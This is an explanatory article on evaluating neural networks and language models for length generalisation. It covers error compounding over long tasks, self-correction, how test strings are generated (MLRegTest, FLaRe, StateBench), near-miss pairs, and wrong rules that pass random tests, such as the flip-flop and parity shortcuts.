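Many tasks consist of a long series of steps, such as the columns of an addition. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs of 50 steps without an error. A tester might treat this as 50,000 error-free steps and apply the 3/k rule. The error rate per step could then still be as high as 3 in 50,000.

If that rate also holds for later steps and errors are independent, the probability that a run of 10,000 steps has no errors is (1 − 0.00006)<sup>10,000</sup>, or 55%. The clean sample is therefore consistent with failure in up to about 45% of the long runs, though the model may make no errors.

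To bring the limit at 10,000 steps down to 1%, the tester needs about 3 million clean steps. These could be 60,000 runs of 50 steps or 300 runs of 10,000. The longer runs are better if the tester can generate and score them, because they need no assumption about how the error rate changes over a run.

### Does the error rate per step stay constant?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins with the same calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, its success rate falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. Half the runs get through 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

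They then tested the assumption of a constant rate on language models. Each model received a dictionary that gave common words whole-number values from −99 to 99. In every turn it got one word and had to add that word's value to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

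Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if it was right relative to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old mistakes carried forward could not alone explain the decline. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

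*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of how such an effect could build up. It assumes that the failure probability at each step is a clean rate q plus a constant c times the sum of the failure probabilities at all earlier steps. The failure probability at step t is then q(1 + c)<sup>t−1</sup>. With c = 0.01, it would be about 2.7 times the clean rate by step 100. The formula is only an illustration, and the paper does not fit it to data.

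Self-conditioning doesn't affect a test that fails a run at the first error, because the history contains no errors until then. The result of such a test depends on how the error rate changes after a long correct history. For the largest models, that rate hardly changed over 100 turns. But Sinha and colleagues also found that models which did very well over 100 turns became steadily less accurate per turn when the task went on for longer. Extrapolating from the first 100 turns would therefore have overestimated their accuracy on the longer task.

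In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on four tasks. A constant-rate curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But a curve can fit well overall and still be far off in particular cases. In one task, which required following a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time, Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with 4 links but only 13% of the time with 16. All the scores for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. Succeeding in all 15 runs at 4 links is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18%. If the failure rate per link were constant, the model should therefore have succeeded at least 45% of the time at 16 links.

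Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence that the first error becomes more likely over time, because many of the later steps come from runs that had already gone wrong.

Other experiments contradict the assumption that errors occur independently at a constant rate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on repetitive tasks with a single right answer, errors accumulated faster than independence predicts once the output passed a certain length, typically between 10 and 300 items. A 50-step test could easily end before that point. The content of the input also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserting blocks of other material made models lose track of a counter that they wrote out and read back at every step, but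 did much less harm to the processing within each step.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each event must cause the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. A constant error rate would also produce a decline, so this result does not show whether the rate rises with length.

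The error rate can also appear to fall when the risk for each input is constant. Suppose half the inputs carry a 10% risk of error at every step and the other half carry none. The success rate is 95% after one step and 67% after ten, and it levels off near 50%. The error rate seems to fall because the runs still free of errors increasingly come from the half with no risk. In such a case the constant-rate calculation is too pessimistic, so the 45% limit for 10,000 steps still holds if the long runs have the same mix of inputs. The limit can fail if the risk rises during a run.

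This problem has affected research on AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates such agents, compares their success rates with the time each task takes a human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, though he called the evidence "merely suggestive". In 2026 he concluded that the rate declines during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao showed that the curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

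Repeated runs provide more information about how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant within each task, two successful runs of a task are as likely as one successful run of a task twice as long, since both require avoiding failure over the same total length. If the risk rises during a task, two successful short runs are more likely. Zhao found that they were more likely for five leading models in METR's first data release, which is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The argument assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which cannot be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length. Someone testing parity or addition can check this assumption directly by extending the same input.

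### Can models correct their own errors?

The compounding calculation assumes that one error ruins a run. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this is wrong for language models, which often revise earlier statements as they write. It also argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens (words or pieces of words), while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If only 10 tokens in 1,000 carry a 1% risk of error, the whole text is right 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 do. The key-token argument is more persuasive for prose than for parity, where every bit affects the answer.

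Even slow correction could make a large difference. Suppose a model keeps a running value. At each step, a correct value becomes wrong with probability e, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability r. Over a long run, the probability that the value is wrong settles at e/(e + r). If e is 6 in 100,000 and r is 1%, the final answer is wrong in only 0.6% of long runs, compared with 45% if the model never recovers. But runs with no errors contain no information about r, so the tester has to measure it another way, such as by deliberately inserting errors.

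*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) did this by inserting mistakes into models' reasoning on maths problems. All the models corrected some of them, but every model except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. More capable models are not always better at correcting errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which used older models, the weaker ones corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest. The paper suggests that the strongest model's remaining errors were harder to fix.

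Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Without the instruction, wrong answers in their history did not make these reasoning models more likely to make further errors, but this does not correct a total that is already wrong.

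Procedures around the model can help more. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, through 196 dependent tool calls, and made the arithmetic reliable by comparing repeated answers. In *LEAD* (2026), a method meant to let models recover from mistakes enabled OpenAI's o4-mini to solve a checkers puzzle that takes 195 moves. When the puzzle was split into strictly separate steps, the model failed on versions longer than 143 moves. The error rate depends on both the model and the procedure, so a tester extrapolating from short runs has to use the same procedure in them as in the long ones.

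## Choosing the long inputs to test

Long natural examples are scarce, so the tester usually has to write a program that generates the test inputs. That program determines which long inputs are common and which almost never appear, and no program does this neutrally. Even flipping a fair coin for every bit produces long strings that are nearly all alike in some respects, such as having close to half ones.

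### Random long strings resemble one another

In a string of n fair coin flips, the share of ones has a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. That is 5 points at length 100 and 0.5 points at length 10,000. About 95% of the longer strings are therefore between 49% and 51% ones, and a test on a million of them would almost certainly include none with 55% ones.

Long runs and long repeated blocks are also rare in random strings. The longest run of ones is typically about 6 bits at length 100 and only 12 or 13 at length 10,000. About one in 200,000 strings of length 10,000 has a run of 30 ones. At length 1,000, fewer than one string in 2,000 contains the same 30-bit block twice.

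Almost all random long inputs can also have the same answer, as they did for the variant of parity that limits the number of a's. For example, if you choose each bracket in a string by coin flip, the brackets balance 1.6% of the time at length 20 and 0.16% at length 100.

Longer random inputs also do not necessarily require longer memory. In the flip-flop task with a write probability of 0.1, the chance that the last write was more than 100 instructions back is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000, whether the string has 500 instructions or 50,000. Lengthening the string adds earlier instructions for the model to ignore, but it hardly tests whether the model can remember a bit for longer.

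Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that language models do much worse at copying when the text repeats itself. They built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and flipping each symbol with some probability. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce the strings exactly. All three succeeded less often when more of the blocks survived intact, even though the strings were all the same length.

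Wen and colleagues suspect that the models may search the input for the last few symbols they wrote and copy whatever comes next, without tracking their position. In a coin-flip string, a run of 30 symbols almost always identifies a single place, but in a string that repeats a ten-symbol block, it matches almost a hundred. If this explanation is right, coin flips produce some of the easiest strings to copy, and a test that used only those would miss the problem.

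Their main tests of these models used two other generators. One used a biased coin, with the bias drawn from seven values between 5% and 95%. The other started with one symbol and repeatedly joined two copies of the string with a random symbol between them.

### More bits or more ones

Choosing each bit by coin flip also makes several measures of length increase together. Going from 20 to 40 bits raises the average number of 1s from 10 to 20, so a parity model that fails on the longer strings may be failing because of the extra bits or the extra 1s.

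Anil and colleagues separated the effect of string length from that of the number of ones. Besides testing parity on longer strings, they ran a test in which every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones changed. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30, giving each number the same weight. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Since only a one changes the running parity, they consider the number of ones the more relevant measure of length for transformers.

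Testing on coin-flip strings would have hidden most of this failure. About 95.7% of 30-bit coin-flip strings have between 10 and 20 ones. A model that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest would score 98% on coin-flip strings, but only 68% on a test that weights every number of ones from 1 to 30 equally.

The average also doesn't show how the models failed. Outside the training range, accuracy alternated between nearly 100% and 0% with each additional one in the string. The models tended to give one answer to every string with many more ones than zeros and the other to every string with many more zeros, so they were right for every second number of ones.

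In a second task, Anil and colleagues gave models short programs that assign true or false to variables. They could measure a program's length by its number of lines, or by its longest chain of assignments in which each depends on the one before. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines did well on longer programs if their chains were no longer than those in training. A tester who counted lines could therefore report success without having tested longer chains.

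Some rules take no more work to apply to longer inputs. *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* (2026) trains models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tests them on 8,192 sequences of 40 to 256. In one of its four tasks, the model must decide whether a string made from two different symbols changes symbol an even number of times. This is true exactly when the first and last symbols match, so lengthening the string only moves those two symbols further apart.

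Yang and colleagues measured length by the number of tokens a model must generate to evaluate an expression, and tested nesting depth separately. But the size of a problem's parts could still grow with length. Their recursive model works on one part at a time, and some long problems had unusually large parts. On problems more than five times the training limit, accuracy was 76.4%, but it rose to 85.0% when they filtered out problems with oversized parts. The smallest group in their length test had 72 problems, and 55 correct answers out of 72 would give 76.4%. With so few problems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 85%.

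Matching inputs on one kind of length can also make them differ on another. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests language models on manipulating characters, compares English words with random letter strings whose lengths are drawn from a word list. English prose repeats short words often, but a word list contains each only once, so the documents made of random strings were longer, averaging 3,593 characters against 2,128 for the English ones.

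*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in training data. Its simplest generator produces either a string of a's or a parity string, and one setting controls how often it produces each. Changing that setting changes both the number of parity strings and the average string length. If a model trained on few parity strings does badly on parity, the cause could be too few examples, the change in lengths, or the difficulty of parity itself.

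They therefore developed a way to sample data in which a chosen feature occurs an exact number of times, without changing the generator's other settings. In experiments on a large set of automata, sampling this way reversed the apparent relation between the amount of practice and performance. A tester can do the same with test strings by fixing the number of ones at each length.

### Three ways to draw a string of a given length

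Often the tester needs strings that a rule accepts, and these can be rare. Among all strings of 20 letters over a 64-letter alphabet, only 0.46% contain "aa". Drawing random strings and discarding the failures would waste more than 99% of them, so testers generate accepted strings directly from the rule's automaton. There are at least three ways to do this for a fixed length:

- *Equal strings.* Every accepted string of that length has the same chance.
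- *Equal steps.* At each point, the generator chooses evenly among the next symbols that can still lead to an accepted string of that length.
- *Fixed steps.* The tester gives every step of the automaton a probability before choosing a length, and then samples from the strings that happen to have the right length.

Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *MLRegTest*, a large collection of tests for neural networks, found that equal steps can badly skew where a pattern appears. Their example is the rule "contains aa" over 64 letters, at length 20. At each of the first 18 positions, all 64 letters are still possible, because "aa" can always come later. The generator rarely picks two a's in a row by chance, so it usually reaches the last two letters without an "aa" and has to write one there. In 98% of the strings, the first "aa" is the last two letters, so a model that looked only at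 those letters would do very well. With equal strings, the first "aa" is about equally likely to be at any position, and it is the last two letters only 5% of the time.

But the equal-steps method is the best of the three at producing some rare strings. For example, at length 50, the rule "only a's, or anything that starts with b" accepts 2<sup>49</sup> strings that start with b and only one that starts with a, the string of all a's. The equal-steps method chooses evenly between a and b for the first letter, so about half of the strings it produces are all a's. The equal-strings method would almost never produce that string.

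| Method | "Contains aa", length 20: first "aa" in the last two letters | "Only a's, or starts with b", length 50: only a's |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strings | 5% | 1 in 560 trillion |
| Equal steps | 98% | 50% |
| Fixed steps | 6% | 1 in 880,000 |

The fixed-steps figures use the probabilities from FLaRe, the test collection in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024). At each state, every possible next symbol is equally likely, and stopping counts as one more option if the string so far is acceptable. After an initial a, the only options are another a or stopping, so half the strings stop at each point, while after an initial b there are three options, so only a third stop. By length 50, almost all the remaining strings started with b.

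Generating strings and keeping only those of length 50 would be slow, so Butoi and colleagues compute the right probabilities in advance. Let p(q→r) be the probability of a step from state q to state r, and let B<sub>i</sub>(q) be the probability that the automaton, starting from q, produces exactly i more symbols and then stops. B<sub>0</sub>(q) is the probability of stopping immediately. For larger i,

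B<sub>i</sub>(q) = Σ p(q→r) B<sub>i−1</sub>(r),

where the sum covers every step out of q. The generator first picks a length evenly from those the rule allows. Then, at state q with i symbols left to write, it takes the step to r with probability p(q→r) B<sub>i−1</sub>(r) / B<sub>i</sub>(q). Their version handles all lengths in a single computation, which makes strings of up to 500 symbols practical. If we replace every step probability, and every stopping probability at an accepting state, with 1, then B<sub>i</sub>(q) counts strings and the same procedure gives the equal-strings method.

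Choosing the length separately matters because generators that decide at each step whether to stop seldom produce long strings. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) trains networks on strings of n a's followed by n b's, where n has a 70% chance of increasing by one at each step until it stops. Only 0.08% of such strings have n above 20. A test set drawn the same way would mostly miss failures like one in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), where a network ended these strings too early, by a margin that grew with n.

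The 2025 paper avoids sampling in its tests. For the a's and b's, it checks every n up to the largest in training and then 1,000 more values. This is feasible because each n has only one valid string. There are too many balanced bracket strings to do the same, so it checks every valid string of up to ten symbols. With one type of bracket, there are 65 of these, including the empty string. But the training strings could have up to 200 symbols, so this exhaustive test almost certainly contained nothing longer than the training data and therefore did not test length generalisation.

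### Inputs that should get a "no"

A test also needs strings that the rule rejects. Random strings are easy to generate, but they often differ from accepted ones in obvious ways. In a random string of 100 brackets, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by 8 on average, so a model can reject most such strings by comparing the two totals, without checking the nesting.

FLaRe therefore uses two kinds of rejected string in equal proportion. For one kind, Butoi and colleagues draw a length and choose every symbol at random. For the other, they take an accepted string and insert, delete or replace symbols at random, usually only a few. In both cases, they try again if the resulting string satisfies the rule.

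The edited strings were harder. Butoi and colleagues took 50 rejected strings for each of two rules and computed how many edits each string was from the nearest accepted one. The transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away, although its training data included many of these. Fifty strings per rule are enough to show the pattern but not to estimate an error rate at each distance.

Combining easy and hard strings into one score can make a weak model look good. Under one FLaRe rule, a valid string is a series of moves around a five-position circle, followed by a digit giving the final position. No model scored above 93%. The strings that were hardest for all three types of network had the right format but the wrong digit. If such strings make up about 7% of a test, a model that checks only the format will score about 93%.

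A stricter design uses near-miss pairs, in which two inputs differ by one edit but have opposite correct answers. A model that responds only to the general look of a string will usually give both the same answer and so get one wrong.

But near-miss pairs don't catch every wrong rule. Changing, adding or removing one bracket in a balanced string always makes the totals of opening and closing brackets unequal, so a model that only compares totals would get every near-miss pair right. Exposing it takes two edits that keep the totals equal, such as swapping an opening bracket with a closing one. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) makes its rejected strings by swapping or replacing brackets, some close together and some far apart. It checks that every result is invalid, which is necessary because some swaps leave the string balanced. For example,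 swapping the middle two brackets of (()) gives ()().

### MLRegTest

MLRegTest separately measures how much accuracy models lose on near-miss pairs and on longer strings. It contains 1,800 rules that finite automata can compute, in 16 classes, over alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 letters. Some rules forbid certain blocks of letters, some require letters in a certain order, and some count letters modulo a number, as parity does.

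Van der Poel and colleagues designed these rules by hand because random ones were too similar. Of the automata they generated at random, with up to 20 states and 10 symbols, an average of 88% computed one very simple type of rule, which a model can check by looking for forbidden blocks in a short sliding window.

For each rule, they trained four kinds of network (a simple recurrent network, two recurrent designs called GRU and LSTM, and a transformer) separately on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings. This gave 21,600 models. The training strings had 20 to 29 letters. They ran each model on four tests, and in each test the rule accepted half the strings. Two tests used strings of 20 to 29 letters and two used strings of 31 to 50. At each range of lengths, one test used strings drawn with the equal-strings method and the other used near-miss pairs. No test string had appeared in training.

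| Network | Short random | Long random | Short near-miss | Long near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 94.4% | 88.8% | 78.1% | 73.4% |
| Simple recurrent | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |

Near-miss pairs lowered average accuracy by about 15 points, and longer strings lowered it by about 5. The transformer scored 96.1% on short random strings but 75.8% on near-miss pairs of the same length. The lower score suggests that it had not learned most of the rules, which the score on random strings could have hidden. It also shows that much of the problem was there before the strings got longer.

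The near-miss scoring is also more lenient than it looks, because van der Poel and colleagues scored each string separately. A model that gives the same answer to both strings in every pair still gets 50%. The transformer's accuracy was 69.0%, so it could have been right about both strings in as few as 38% of the pairs.

The pattern reversed in two of the 16 classes, where the longer strings lowered scores more than the near-miss pairs did. One of these classes contains the rules that count modulo a prime number, including parity. A natural explanation for parity is that one edit can reverse the right answer for any string. Random strings are therefore already as close to the boundary as near-miss pairs, so choosing pairs adds little difficulty.

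On average, the models did better with larger alphabets, scoring 81.2% with 4 letters and 85.6% with 64. This may be partly because any given letter appears less often in a random string when the alphabet is larger. Of all 40-letter strings over a 64-letter alphabet, 87% contain the letter a at most once. "Is the number of a's even?" is then usually the same question as "is there no a?", and longer strings rarely require the model to count high.

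These results come from small networks, with 13,000 to 1.1 million parameters. Van der Poel and colleagues used 32 of the rules to choose one set of training settings for each kind of network, then kept those settings for all the other rules. The averages also include models trained on only 1,000 strings. Across all tests, accuracy was 76.9% for those models and 88.7% for models trained on 100,000 strings, so some of the errors come from too little training data.

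The training data contained no strings shorter than 20 letters, which may have made some rules harder to learn. An earlier study that trained recurrent networks on shorter strings found that the networks could learn to count modulo a number. The longest test strings were less than twice as long as the longest training strings, so the 5-point loss cannot be extrapolated to strings ten times as long.

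### Larger increases in length

The FLaRe benchmark, which has 18 rules, tests much further beyond the training length. Butoi and colleagues trained networks of about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500. The transformers averaged 56% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, and 97% on deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. The LSTMs averaged 90% and 95% on the same two tasks. The test has only about 10 strings per length, so a perfect score at one length would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26% at that length.

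*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) has more data in each length range. It trains models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tests them on 1,000 strings in each range from 51–100 to 451–500. The models must report the automaton's state as they read. For some rules, the latest symbol alone reveals the state, so the paper inserts a separator after each symbol and asks for the state only at the separators.

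*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which measures length by the number of assignments to variables and goes up to 64,000. It produces every test sequence at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, variables receive new values and swap values with each other. An easier version replaces each swap with an addition, such as x = x + 5, and another replaces it with the value that the swap would have produced. At the easiest level, every variable keeps its starting value. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so differences between the levels do not come from length.

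The hardest sequences contain between 1 and 64 new values, whatever their length. This avoids the weakness of the random flip-flop strings, because if new values arrived at a constant rate, a model could ignore everything before the last few. With at most 64 new values in 64,000 assignments, the model has to follow long series of swaps.

The paper's models had 275 million parameters and were trained on 8 to 256 assignments. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments at the three easier levels. With swaps, the better version of Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate only up to about ten times the training length. Transformers with a standard position encoding also stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length at the easier levels, but they did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

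Four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well when the sequences contained only fixed or overwritten values. With additions or swaps, they fell to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Testing at only one of the four levels would have been very misleading about how well these models handle long inputs.

The format of the test also matters. StateBench presents each sequence in six formats, including program code and a series of changes to spreadsheet cells. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect on the easiest level in one format and close to chance on the same sequences in the spreadsheet format. Except for the commercial models, the main results give each pretrained model's best score across the six formats.

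### What to record

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers test language models, concludes that the choice between typical inputs and inputs designed to cause failures depends on the purpose of the test. Random samples suit estimates of average error, while near-miss pairs and unusual strings are better for finding out whether the model follows the target rule. A tester who uses both kinds of input should score them separately, because a combined average depends on how many of each the tester included.

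Readers can interpret the scores only if they know how the tester made the inputs. For parity, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure of length | Number of bits, with results also broken down by number of ones |
| Training data | 1 to 50 bits, every length equally likely, fair coin flips |
| Test lengths | 60, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 bits |
| Group A | 1,000 coin-flip strings at each length |
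| Group B | 1,000 strings at each length, with the number of ones drawn evenly from zero to the full length |
| Group C | 1,000 strings at each length, made by repeating a random block of 2 to 20 bits |
| Correct answers | Half odd and half even in groups A and B; actual shares reported for group C |
| Near-miss partners | For every string, a copy with one bit flipped at a random position; a pair counts only if both answers are right |
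| Features measured afterwards | Smallest and largest number of ones, longest run, longest repeated block |
| Input format | Bits separated by spaces, with the exact prompt if the model is a language model |
| Files | The generator's code, its random seed and the strings themselves |

Measuring features of the generated strings can reveal patterns that are not obvious from the generator's description. For example, recording where "aa" first appears would show that nearly all the strings from the equal-steps method have it at the end.

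## Wrong rules that pass random tests

A shortcut passes a random test when the inputs that expose it are rare under the test distribution. If the shortcut and the target rule disagree on a random test input with probability p, then by the 3/k rule a tester needs about 3/p independent inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut fail. Since p depends on the test distribution as well as the shortcut, a wrong rule that passes a test on one distribution can fail almost immediately on another.

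Developers tend to draw training and test examples from the same generator, so inputs too rare to appear in the test may also have been too rare in training to correct the model.

### Three shortcuts

Suppose a model adds two numbers column by column, but uses only the five columns to the right when it works out the carry into a column. It misses any carry that starts further away. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to at least 10 and start a carry, and 10 sum to exactly 9 and pass on a carry from the right. The model therefore makes a mistake when five columns in a row sum to 9 and the column to their right starts a carry. The probability of this at any one place is 0.45 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 4.5 in a million. A 100-digit sum has 95 places where this can happen, so the model gets about 4 in 10,000 random sums wrong.

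The model always fails on 99…9 + 1. With a hundred nines, the right answer is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, but the model returns 94 nines followed by six zeros. If it used ten columns instead of five, it would still fail on this sum, even though it would get only about 4 random sums in a billion wrong.

Longer random numbers make this shortcut easier to catch, because they contain more places where a long carry can start. For other shortcuts, longer random inputs make the test weaker. One example is a model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a string of a's and b's contains "aa". The number of strings without "aa" grows with length as the Fibonacci sequence, because each one is a shorter such string followed by b or ba. At length 20, 17,711 of the 1,048,576 strings lack "aa", so the model is wrong on 1.7% of them. At length 50, it is wrong on only 3 in 100,000, so a tester who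 lengthened the strings to make the test harder would have made it nearly useless. Choosing strings so that half of them lack "aa" fixes the problem, since the model then scores 50% at any length.

The third shortcut is for the flip-flop task. The model looks for the latest write among the previous 64 instructions, ignores the answers to earlier reads, and guesses if it finds no write. In a long string where 10% of instructions are writes, the chance of finding none is 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or 0.12%. Half the guesses are right, so the model errs on about 0.06% of reads. If only 1% of instructions are writes, the chance of finding none is 53%, and the model errs on about 26% of reads.

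| Shortcut | Random test inputs | Error rate | Chance of passing 1,000 independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries from at most five columns away | 100-digit sums | 0.043% | 65% |
| Carries from at most five columns away | 1,000-digit sums | 0.45% | 1% |
| Always "yes" to "contains aa?" | 20 letters | 1.7% | 1 in 25 million |
| Always "yes" to "contains aa?" | 50 letters | 0.003% | 97% |
| Memory of 64 instructions | 10% writes | 0.06% | 55% |
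| Memory of 64 instructions | 1% writes | 26% | practically zero |

### The flip-flop experiments

Liu and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in real networks. Their baseline was a transformer with 19 million parameters, which they trained on 160,000 strings of 256 instructions each, with 10% writes. They then tested it on three sets of strings of the same length:

- 1,000 new strings from the training distribution, with 26,508 reads
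- 100,000 sparse strings, with 1% writes and 353,875 reads
- 3,000 dense strings, with 45% writes and 345,781 reads

The transformers made no errors on the first set, apart from a few runs that had not finished learning. Most of them made errors on the sparse and dense strings. All the strings were the same length as the training strings, so greater length cannot explain these errors.

Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of the baseline that differed only in their random seeds, and the copies had very different error rates on the rare strings. The error rate could also rise and fall during a single training run while the score on ordinary strings stayed perfect. In a smaller experiment, they varied the starting parameters and the order of the training data separately, and both affected the error rate.

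The 64-instruction shortcut would have made about a dozen errors on the first test set, so that set would probably have exposed it. But a model with a memory of 128 instructions would almost certainly have passed. It would get only one read in 1.4 million wrong when 10% of the instructions are writes, but about 14% of the later reads wrong in sparse strings.

A limited memory still doesn't fully explain the transformers' results. They made errors on dense strings, where the latest write is almost always close by, and were mostly right on sparse strings even when the latest write was far away. Liu and colleagues suggest several other causes. One is that attention spreads its weight over more positions as the input gets longer. They prove that, with fixed parameters, attention can become too diffuse to pick out a single position.

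A simplified model shows how this could produce errors that a random test misses. Suppose attention gives the latest write 148 times as much weight as each other instruction, and the network answers with whichever bit has more total weight. With 256 instructions, it fails only if at least 202 of the other 255 bits are the opposite of the stored one, which practically never happens in random strings. With 10,000 instructions, the other bits outweigh the stored one in about 7% of random strings. Random tests at the training length would therefore have found no errors, even though "write 1" followed by 255 ignored zeros would have caused one at that length.

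Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, with only 133,000 parameters and a twentieth as many training steps. It made no errors on the sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs. This is much stronger evidence than an error-free result on the training distribution, because difficult cases are common in these tests. But the tests don't cover much longer gaps between a write and a read, where Liu and colleagues say recurrent networks might fail.

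They then tried to fix the transformers, training more than 10,000. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of 25 runs then made no detected errors. More ordinary data or more training steps helped much less, and improved results on sparse strings while worsening them on dense ones. Randomly switching off half of the input representation during training cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalties that made attention concentrate on fewer positions cut errors about tenfold, but some of the resulting networks concentrated on the wrong write. None of the changes that kept the same training distribution reliably removed the errors.

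Later designs did better on this test. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) lets a transformer count positions by content. If it counts only writes, for example, the latest write is always at position 1, however many ignores follow it. The paper reports that this method makes fewer errors than earlier position encodings. *TRA* (2025), which changes how attention selects positions, reports 100% accuracy across seeds and claims to be the first transformer to solve the benchmark fully. The paper also introduces a harder version, in which an instruction specifies which occurrence of a trigger letter to use. For "before first" with the trigger a, the answer for the string bcxaklcaztyab is x.

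### Parity by counting

A plausible shortcut for parity is to count the ones and look up in a table whether the total is odd. This works for every total in the table, but a network that learned the table from examples may have no correct entry for a total it rarely saw.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found evidence that transformers do something like this. They trained transformers on random strings of 100 symbols to report an automaton's state after every symbol. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new strings from the same distribution.

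"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" uses "shortcut" to mean a network that computes an automaton's states exactly with far fewer layers than there are input symbols. For parity, one layer can be enough. Attention adds up the ones in parallel, and the next part of the network converts the total to odd or even. This method is correct if the conversion works for every possible total. If training covers only some totals, the network may have learned a shortcut in the usual sense, a wrong rule that is nearly always right.

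Random training strings rarely contain a high number of ones. Of a million coin-flip strings of 100 bits, only about 16 have more than 70 ones. Accuracy fell as Liu and colleagues moved the probability of a one further from the 50% used in training. When they plotted accuracy against the number of ones, the failures occurred at counts that were rare in training. Anil and colleagues had found that language models' accuracy depended on the number of ones in a similar way.

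The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the transformers had seen all the numbers used in the test, helped but did not fix the problem. We would expect this if unfamiliar totals were part of the cause.

An LSTM kept perfect accuracy in all these tests, as did a transformer that wrote out the state after each symbol and used an attention scheme favouring recent positions. Both could compute each new state from the previous one, without needing the total.

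Liu and colleagues examined the attention patterns of only a few networks and didn't claim that these networks matched the paper's theoretical constructions. The counting explanation therefore rests mainly on where the errors occurred.

### Two ways to generate the same logic problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in simple logic problems. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and some rules, such as "if happy and cautious, then kind". The model must decide whether another statement about Alice follows. The hardest problems take six steps.

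They trained BERT, an older language model, on problems from two generators. The rule-first generator picked facts and rules at random, then computed the answer. The label-first generator first set which statements were true, then picked rules consistent with them. Both could produce every problem in the set, so a model that had learned to apply the rules should have done well on problems from either.

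BERT trained on rule-first problems scored 95.5% on new six-step problems from the same generator, but 57.3% on label-first ones. BERT trained on label-first problems scored 99.0% on new label-first problems and 69.2% on rule-first ones. On two-step problems, its scores were 99.9% for label-first and 53.0% for rule-first.

Zhang and colleagues set the network's parameters by hand so that it applied the rules one step per layer. This version solved every problem, so the network was large enough to do so, but training had found different parameters.

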